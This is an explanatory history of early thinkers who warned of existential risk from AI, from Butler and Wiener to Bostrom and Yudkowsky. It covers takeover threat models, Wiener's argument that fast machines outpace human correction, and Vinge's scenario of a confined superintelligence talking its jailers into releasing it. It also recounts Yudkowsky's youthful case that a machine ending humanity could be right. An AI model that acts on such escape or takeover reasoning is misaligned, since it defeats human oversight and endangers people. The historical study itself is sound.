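# Backgrounds and motives of the early advocates of concern about AI existential risk

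## Who were the early advocates, and what did they warn of?

Concern about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or drastic, irreversible damage to humanity's future. Few people held this view in the 2000s. Katja Grace, a researcher who later co-founded AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, went to stay with some of them in 2009. She recalls that there were about twenty at the southern end of California's San Francisco Bay, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. Many of the first advocates had never worked in AI, including a philosopher, a self-taught writer, an astrophysicist and a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype.

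### The warning

The simplest warning was that people could not correct a machine that was far more capable than them and pursued different goals from theirs. In *Existential Risks*, the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave this warning one paragraph in a long list of ways humanity might end. He wrote that the makers of the first superintelligent machine might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a giant computer to work out the answer, killing the person who asked.

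Bostrom describes the mistake in the story as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. The mistake doesn't require malice. The person wanted many things besides the answer, and presumably cared more about staying alive. The machine's only aim is to find the answer, and more computing power helps it do that.

The argument holds only if such a machine can be built, its makers are prone to get its goals wrong, and its greater intelligence gives it so much power that people cannot stop it or rewrite its goals once they notice the error. Bostrom marked the point about power as an assumption. Without it, a wrong goal would be an ordinary engineering fault that somebody finds and repairs. He also observed that people learned to manage older dangers, such as epidemics and car accidents, by trial and error, which is impossible with a disaster that nobody survives.

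In 2002, Bostrom ranked the sudden forms of extinction roughly by probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. He offered this order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

The early advocates also saw potential benefits in the technology. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) reviewed the literature as of the mid-2010s and found that most authors expected a superintelligence to bring the best consequences imaginable if it had the right goals and the worst if it had the wrong ones. Pueyo, a critic, objects that this made the danger look like a technical problem of programming goals and ignored the economic and political system in which companies develop AI.

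The early advocates did not agree on when this would happen. Pueyo cites a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Grace recalls that in 2014 most of the people around her thought the risks were at least a decade away, and that they disagreed about whether it was futile to start work so early.

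### The basic terms

The standard definition of "existential risk" comes from the same 2002 paper. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

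The second half of that definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom included "crunches", in which human life continues but humankind never develops into "posthumanity", a condition beyond present human limits. Someone who sees no loss in staying human would not call that a catastrophe, so the term reflected a particular hope about the future from the start.

That hope belongs to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to encourage public discussion of technologies that might enhance human capacities, according to Edge's profile *Nick Bostrom*.

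A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Chess programs have beaten human world champions since 1997, but they are not superintelligent because they can do little else.

The rationalist community grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers discussed how to reason well and, often, what the future might hold. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces the community's origin to November 2006, when the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed helped start Overcoming Bias as a group blog. LessWrong grew partly out of that blog.

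Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. According to Edge's profile *Toby Ord*, the Oxford moral philosopher co-founded the movement, and his earlier work dealt with global health and poverty.

Some people moved in all of these circles, but membership of one did not determine a person's view of AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise a transhumanist picture of superintelligence, with a bestselling book in 2005. In 2008 he co-founded a "Singularity University", which Pueyo reads as an attempt to hasten the change. Effective altruists were still debating in 2013 whether extinction risk, global poverty or animal welfare deserved priority.

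### Who counts as an early advocate

The early advocates are the people who argued publicly that AI posed an existential risk, or who worked on the problem, before 2015. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but people who took up the cause after that had famous allies and a chance of being paid for the work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller. In October Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he was concerned too, many AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for such research.

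The founders of the first groups to protest against AI development were a separate set of people who started later, in a different climate. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recounts that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

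Advocates described here as having no AI career had not held a job in AI research or engineering before they took up the concern, but some had technical training. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree that included artificial intelligence and a master's thesis in computational neuroscience, though his later posts were in philosophy and policy. Ord began as a computer science student at the University of Melbourne. The University of Oxford lists a science degree with honours and an arts degree from his years in Melbourne, followed by two graduate degrees at Oxford. The Conversation's author page *Toby Ord* describes his background as a combination of theoretical computer science and analytic philosophy. Both men could follow a technical argument about algorithms, but neither had built AI systems for a living. That experience matters more for judging what a particular method can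 do than for judging what follows from a badly chosen goal.

Some early advocates did have careers in AI. Shane Legg took his doctorate at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, and did research at University College London's Gatsby computational neuroscience unit before co-founding the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, he spoke candidly about the dangers of the technology he was building, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. TIME reports that in the same interview he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%.

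Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the keynote address at an Oxford conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013. In April 2014, he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warned in an article that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro also came to the subject from inside the field.

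The AI profession had also looked at the question. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, gathered leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel's members seem to have taken the eventual arrival of human-level AI for granted, according to Pueyo's reading of its documents. They were more sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself, although some of them wanted more research on it. The outsiders differed from these researchers mostly in how much of their working lives they gave to the subject.

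### The organisations

Four organisations gave the concern an institutional home before 2015. The dates below follow Pueyo's chronology.

| Year | Organisation | Who started it | Early focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI | Building advanced AI, and later its risks |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Human enhancement, large-scale risks and methods for thinking about them |
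| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge | Martin Rees, astrophysicist; Huw Price, philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Existential risks, above all from AI |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | A group with scientists, AI engineers and company heads among its founders and advisers | Risks from human-level AI |

"Singularity" in the institute's original name refers to the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future radically unlike the past. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, started a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006, and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

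Organisations did not always take up AI risk when they were founded. Pueyo, describing the Future of Humanity Institute as of 2015, calls superintelligence its flagship topic. Sandberg, who worked there, describes a more gradual move towards the subject. The institute's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes wrote on less relevant subjects to bring in money. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but AI was one topic among several.

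The institute's members had talked about the danger of AI for years, but AI was not a core part of their academic research until about 2010. Their focus shifted almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind among the speakers, and hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

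Bostrom published his warning in 2002, before DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded. The heads of AI companies therefore did not invent the idea of extinction by AI to advertise their products, as some people believe they did. A researcher made the same point in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, calling the story of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" (transcript on openparliament.ca).

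Whether companies later found the idea useful is a separate question. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that they did. As part of its evidence, it notes that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI, whereas the Commission's president was repeating the language of extinction by September 2023. This is evidence about when governments started to listen, and it is compatible with the idea having started twenty years earlier among people with no product to sell.

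### Limits of the evidence

Most accounts of the early advocates' motives are their own, and many date from much later. Grace compiled her year-by-year recollections to rebut the claim about company heads, so she had a reason to pick events that show how old the concern is. Sandberg wrote his history as the Oxford institute closed in 2024. He calls it an oral history and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

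Documents from the time are more reliable than later recollections and can sometimes be used to check them. Legg told TIME that he first made his forecast for 2028 more than two decades ago. The 2011 interview confirms that he held it by then, but not that he made it as early as he remembers. Documents are even weaker evidence of motives. A paper from 2002 shows what its author was willing to argue in public that year, but little about why he wrote it.

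A harder problem is that people who heard the argument and were not persuaded seldom wrote about it. Legg recalls that he used to bring up the arrival of human-level AI and its dangers to see how people would react, because many "found that sort of thing completely bonkers", but those people left no written accounts of these conversations.

The closest thing to a record of outside opinion is an interview series that began in 2011, when a LessWrong member writing as XiXiDu sent established researchers questions about the risks of AI. The form letter, which survives in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, said the sender was not a journalist and had no formal academic position. LessWrong lists replies from the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Littman, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, along with Legg and others. The series is valuable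 because the answers date from before the subject was fashionable, but it is small and includes only experts who were willing to answer a stranger's letter.

Grace estimated that about twenty people living nearby were worried. Nobody counted how many others had heard the same arguments by 2009 and found them unconvincing, so there is no way to work out how persuasive the arguments were. This limits what anyone can infer from the advocates' stories of how they changed their minds.

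## Who warned before there was a movement?

Between 1863 and 2000, a sheep farmer, a mathematician, a statistician, a novelist and a software engineer each published some version of the idea that machines might displace humanity. They had little in common, and one of them meant it as a joke. The earliest of them can't be called outsiders to AI, because AI was not yet a profession. Researchers named the field only in the mid-1950s.

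### Samuel Butler's joke

Samuel Butler was 27 and farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote about machines. He had given up on a career in the Church because he could not in conscience be ordained, and his father had opposed his wish to study art. He told Charles Darwin this in an 1865 letter, which an editor later printed alongside Butler's *Darwin on the Origin of Species*. Butler had read Darwin's book in New Zealand and been fascinated by it, though he admitted he knew nothing of natural history.

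In June 1863, Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press that he signed "Cellarius". He argued that machines descend from earlier machines as animals do from earlier animals, with usefulness to people playing the role of natural selection. People were giving machines ever more power and ability to regulate themselves. Butler predicted that self-regulation would serve machines as intellect had served humans, and that humans would eventually become the inferior race.

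Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, rather than drive them extinct. He thought people would probably live better this way, since machines would need humans to feed, repair and breed them. But later in the letter he calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

Butler reused the material in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and reviewers took its chapters on machines for an attack on Darwin. He wrote to Darwin that he had developed the idea "for mere fun" and used it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). His real target was Joseph Butler's eighteenth-century defence of religion, which argued by analogy.

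Butler had a reason to play the idea down, since he admired Darwin and did not want to offend him. But the 1863 letter does read like a joke. In it, he regrets that a fertile union between two steam engines still seems remote. Butler did take some of his thinking about machines seriously. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that a second newspaper article, written from a different point of view, led him to a theory he considered quite sound, but he made no such claim for the first article.

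Later readers took the satirical prediction in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* seriously. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the book in 1951 when he suggested that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener defended Butler's prediction against people who laughed at it.

### Norbert Wiener: from missiles to purposes

Wiener was a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947.

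In that reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He said the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He therefore said he would publish no more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

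He conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was a protest for form's sake. *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article in an American Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

Wiener warned about machines in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began by rejecting both parts of a popular reassurance, that a machine can only do what people have put into it and that people can therefore always step in.

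Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to match the ones that led to wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and their makers no longer fully controlled how they played.

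Wiener also argued that people could not count on being able to step in. Steering anything depends on feedback, because you have to see what is happening to correct it. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the nerves do not signal where the limbs are, so the patient falls. An operator with an off switch has the same problem if the machine works faster than anyone can follow, because the damage may be done before the operator understands what the machine is doing.

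The third part of the argument concerned the machine's purpose. Wiener gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt because so many bottles go unsold. A more frightening example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want if they cannot interfere with it once it has started.

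This is close to Bostrom's 2002 argument, but Wiener assumed only a fast, literal-minded machine with a badly stated goal, not a superintelligence. The mistake in his factory example is expensive, but the owner survives it. To end humanity, such a machine would need either weapons, as in the missile case, or the very great ability that Bostrom assumed.

Wiener's refusal in 1947 only partly shaped his warning in 1960. He connected the two himself in a later recollection, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, saying that after turning away from secret military work he decided to give the new machines the greatest possible publicity. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the founders of the field were in an uncomfortable moral position, in a passage Radical Notes republished as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. The 1960 article also ends with the scientist's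 duty to imagine where new powers may lead. Its sense of responsibility and its use of missiles as an example plausibly come from the 1947 quarrel.

Wiener's argument about speed and control came from his science of feedback. The historian of science Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traced how Wiener began with a device for predicting the path of an enemy aircraft, came to see it as a model of the pilot and the gunner, and extended it into a general science. In 1947 Wiener saw the danger in the people who would own the missile, but in 1960 he argued that it arose even when the owner meant well. A general with no sympathy for his politics could have accepted every step of the later argument.

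### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes him as the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Of the five, Good was the closest to AI research. He published on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and worked at the Atlas Computer Laboratory and Trinity College, Oxford.

He stated his famous argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. It runs as follows:

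1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

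The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs further support. A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design something better than itself, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If every new machine adds half as much ability as the one before, the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, and progress levels off. For an explosion, the gains have to hold up or come faster and faster.

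In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good bet that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he thought the best hope for an explosion in science was specially bred human geniuses.

The 1962 essay also describes a more concrete route. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

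Only the fifth step contains a warning, and it is in a subordinate clause. He had been blunter in 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

He nonetheless wanted someone to build one soon. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the famous passage almost always leave this sentence out. The earlier essay suggests that he hoped for enormous monthly progress in medicine, sensible political advice, and even a path to world government, with a single machine under United Nations control. American and Soviet machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge.

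Good seems to have lost this confidence later. The journalist James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in a 1998 biographical note Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. But he was arguing for building such machines quickly when he wrote the passage for which later advocates most often quote him as a founder of their concern.

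### Vernor Vinge and the Singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had written science fiction since the 1960s. He presented *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. In the abstract he predicts that within thirty years, by 2023, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. In the text he is more careful, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

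Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good and complained that Good had not pursued its consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought the Singularity could come about by routes other than AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

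Vinge spent much of the paper on whether anyone could prevent this, and he thought not. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their answers. In response, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals.

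Vinge's jailer story assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, but he gave no separate reason why a machine would want to. Wiener's and Bostrom's arguments needed only a goal that somebody had stated badly. Vinge's argument about competition has lasted better, and it does not depend on what the machine wants.

He acknowledged ways he could be wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware of the time ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If so, there might never be a Singularity.

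Judging by his paper, Vinge's idea grew out of a problem in his second job, writing science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and they had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He called himself a technological optimist but admitted that he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, but his practical suggestion was to work on tools that increase human intelligence, which he thought was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

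### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. He had no career in AI, but he had spent his working life making computers more powerful. In his April 2000 Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. In it Joy read a passage about people growing so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off, and found it troubling. On the next page he learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", one of whose bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned the crimes but felt he had to answer the reasoning.

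Bill Joy had expected physical limits to slow the growth of computing power around 2010. His concern became urgent when advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that the growth could continue for another twenty years, which would produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He wrote that he might be helping to build the tools that would replace the human species, and that this made him very uncomfortable.

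Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought the products of all three could copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and huge facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. This worry is broader than a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and much of it concerns misuse by people.

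He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and to the United States' earlier decision to abandon its own biological weapons. Governments would have to verify that everyone complied, and scientists and engineers would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath. Wiener had tried this alone in 1947, and had admitted that the missile engineers could get his paper anyway.

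The best-known proposal to stop some of the work came from a computer executive. Vinge's point about competition is the main difficulty with it, because a country loses far more commercially by giving up better computers than by giving up anthrax. Bostrom sided with Vinge in 2002. He thought a ban on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail, and recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

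### Why they founded no organisation

Four of the five held views that gave them no reason to start a movement. Butler was writing under a pseudonym to amuse himself. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built early. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, though people might influence how it began. Joy wanted treaties and professional codes, which governments and existing professions produce.

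Wiener is the harder case, since he did try to get others to act. He sent his 1947 letter to fellow scientists so that they could decide for themselves what to do. In August 1949, he told Walter Reuther, president of the American auto workers' union, that he had repeatedly tried to contact people about automatic machinery. But his subject in that letter was the effect on factory jobs. That danger threatened an obvious group of people who already had a union, while there was no comparable organisation for the survival of humanity.

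In 1949, the New York Times invited Norbert Wiener to write an essay about the coming machine age, asked for a second draft, and never printed it. A researcher found the essay in MIT's archives in 2012 (dusan, 2013, *Norbert Wiener*).

Technology may also partly explain why no movement formed sooner. A reader alarmed by Wiener's article in 1960 had no easy way to find others who shared the concern. In 1993 Vinge remarked that radical ideas had taken decades to spread when he began writing, but now seemed to take about eighteen months. He also thought people greatly underestimated the internet. By then the Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of transhumanists, were discussing such ideas on a mailing list. An organisation finally appeared in the same year as Joy's essay, but its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, intended it to build advanced AI.

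### Which of them later advocates read

Vinge's and Good's influence on later advocates is the easiest to trace. Yudkowsky has said he discovered the Singularity in Vinge's writing as a teenager. A paper on the risks of AI by his Singularity Institute opens with Good's passage and cites Vinge's 1993 paper. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario.

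The evidence suggests that later advocates rediscovered Wiener's argument. In *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong contributor was "struck by the strong overlap" between the 1960 article and what the site's members had been discussing. The overlap would have been unsurprising if they had learned the argument from him. Stuart Russell has since made Wiener's sentence about purposes widely known.

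In November 2011 a LessWrong user posted a passage from Butler in which machines rule people "with a rod of iron" but do not eat them. The user dated it to 1863, but the wording comes from a later, rewritten version. Butler had called the theory absurd, but this appears in neither the post nor the passage.

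## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky change from builder to critic?

Eliezer Yudkowsky now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, but he helped set up the Singularity Institute to build one quickly. He had held this aim since he was a teenager. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message, he announced a web page that offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

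Yudkowsky described how he had come to reject his early plans in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2008. Some of his plans and messages from the period he described also survive, so his change of mind is better documented than any other early advocate's.

The older documents matter because Yudkowsky wrote the posts from memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he admitted that he could not stand reading his old writing, that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also used the story to teach, drawing lessons about reasoning from each episode and aiming several at people who wanted to build AI without thinking much about its goals. The website Read the Sequences hosts a later book edition of the posts, with small changes such as "intelligence explosion" in place of "Singularity".

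### On the side of technology

When Yudkowsky questioned Judaism as a child, his parents told him that logic has limits and that he would see the truth of the religion once he had more experience. He tried arguing once more at school, got the same response and gave up. By eleven he was nearly an atheist. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalled concluding that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. Years later, when someone told him that a superintelligence might not be moral because intelligence is not the same as wisdom, he took this for the same evasion.

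He has not softened towards religion since. He told the science journalist John Horgan that people who make a mistake should just say "Oops" and not look for ways they were a little right, and that humanity should treat religion the same way (Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

His family also gave him a love of technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembered his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years ago, the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the world would soon run out of food and resources. He came to see history as a long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed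 vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines. He assumed that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits wanted either applause or a ban.

This part of the story is well supported. The saddle joke appears in Yudkowsky (2000), *The Singularitarian Principles*, in a passage arguing against people who want to suppress new technology.

At eleven, Yudkowsky expected to work on nanotechnology, building machines and materials molecule by molecule. Then he came across Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity and decided at once to spend his life bringing it about. His accounts from 1998 and 2008 agree on this.

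Yudkowsky was self-taught. He had written off academic AI as what he called "a sick, dead field" in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, so he read cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology along with some AI. He now thinks he was wrong about the field but doesn't regret the reading, which taught him not to expect one bright idea to explain the mind.

He also claimed in 2008 that his younger self would have been reluctant to define intelligence at all, because researchers kept choosing a narrow definition, building something that met it and announcing success. In December 1996, however, he told the mailing list that he had a "technical definition" of smartness, based on what a person finds obvious, can invent and can understand (*Re: Singularity-worship*). That definition was not mathematical, so he may well have refused to give a mathematical one.

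### The argument for building quickly

The young Yudkowsky had an argument he considered close to a proof. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, warning that he did not fully trust his memory.

Suppose there is a probability *p* that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected value of building a superintelligence is then *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0, where *V* is its value if life has a meaning. The second term is zero, so we can reason as if life has a meaning even though we don't know what it is. People have argued about the meaning of life for 2,500 years, which suggests that the question is too hard for them. A superintelligence could find the answer and would act on it, so we should build one.

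He argued that if the machine wiped out humanity, then either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong and objectors had no grounds for complaint.

He also had reasons to hurry. He wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* that 150,000 people die every day and that delay would condemn many people then alive to death from old age. In 1997 or 1998, he debated whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with nanotechnology. He thought attackers would have the advantage, as they had since the atomic bomb, and realized for the first time that humanity might not survive. His faith in technology weakened for the first time, but he concluded only that AI, which he already planned to build as fast as possible, had to come before nanotechnology.

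The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a superintelligence would find moral truth and act on it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* Yudkowsky asked where the machine would get a procedure for discovering morality if its programmers did not know one and could not write it in. Greater ability would not supply one. A chess program that improves a thousandfold gets better at winning, but does not gain the ability to judge whether it should play. Even a machine that could state the moral truth would need a reason to care about it, whereas the young Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that understood what is right would be compelled by it.

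Some people still defend a version of this step, arguing that moral reasoning is part of general reasoning, so a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also work out that suffering is bad. This might be true if there are moral facts, but anyone who builds the machine on that basis is risking everyone's life on a disputed philosophical theory.

The other mistake was to let the second term vanish. Yudkowsky later pointed out that zero isn't special, and that the calculation works just as well if every outcome is worth 100. Choices depend on differences between outcomes, so a possibility drops out of the calculation only if all the outcomes under it are equally good. They wouldn't be equally good without an objective morality, because people would still want to live. If their preferences count, the second term becomes (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *D* is how much better or worse things get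 by people's own standards. If the machine kills them, *D* is very negative. A reader made much the same point in *Rationality Reading Group*, a 2016 discussion of the posts, saying that the problem of satisfying people's preferences remains whether or not life has a meaning.

### A small inconsistency

By 2000 Yudkowsky believed he had shown that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was. He concluded that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over it, which pleased him because he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. Then, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer to stay alive even if life was meaningless.

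Under his theory, Yudkowsky could reply that if nothing is right, then respecting these people's wishes isn't right either. But they would still have a motive to back a rival project that promised to spare them, so the conflict he thought he had ruled out could still arise. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would object to.

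Yudkowsky therefore started to work out how to give the machine a backup morality, in case it didn't find one itself. He considered this a minor repair. In hindsight, he thought his reasons for doing it hardly mattered. The work required him for the first time to specify what a machine would value, instead of leaving the machine to find out, and he got better at the problem by working on it.

This work led to what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humans. In 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a design for one and analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a person's.

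### An institute for building AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (1999) had already written in *The Plan to Singularity* that the purpose of such an institute was to create a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

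Yudkowsky proposed to publish the core of the program so that volunteers around the world could improve it, and to start an industry around it. He also told supporters to prepare to fight any regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. The project could move to Australia or China if necessary.

The institute at first kept its purpose despite the new worry about the machine's values. When it obtained tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky announced that it was studying seed AI and Friendly AI and had begun promoting Friendly AI to other projects, but that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

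In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. The plan made it easier for him to doubt his old theory, since he could admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, and then 20%, without giving up on the Singularity. It also let him put off rethinking his strategy. With each concession he changed only his reasons for the strategy, and he still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He later thought he should have stopped everything and started again.

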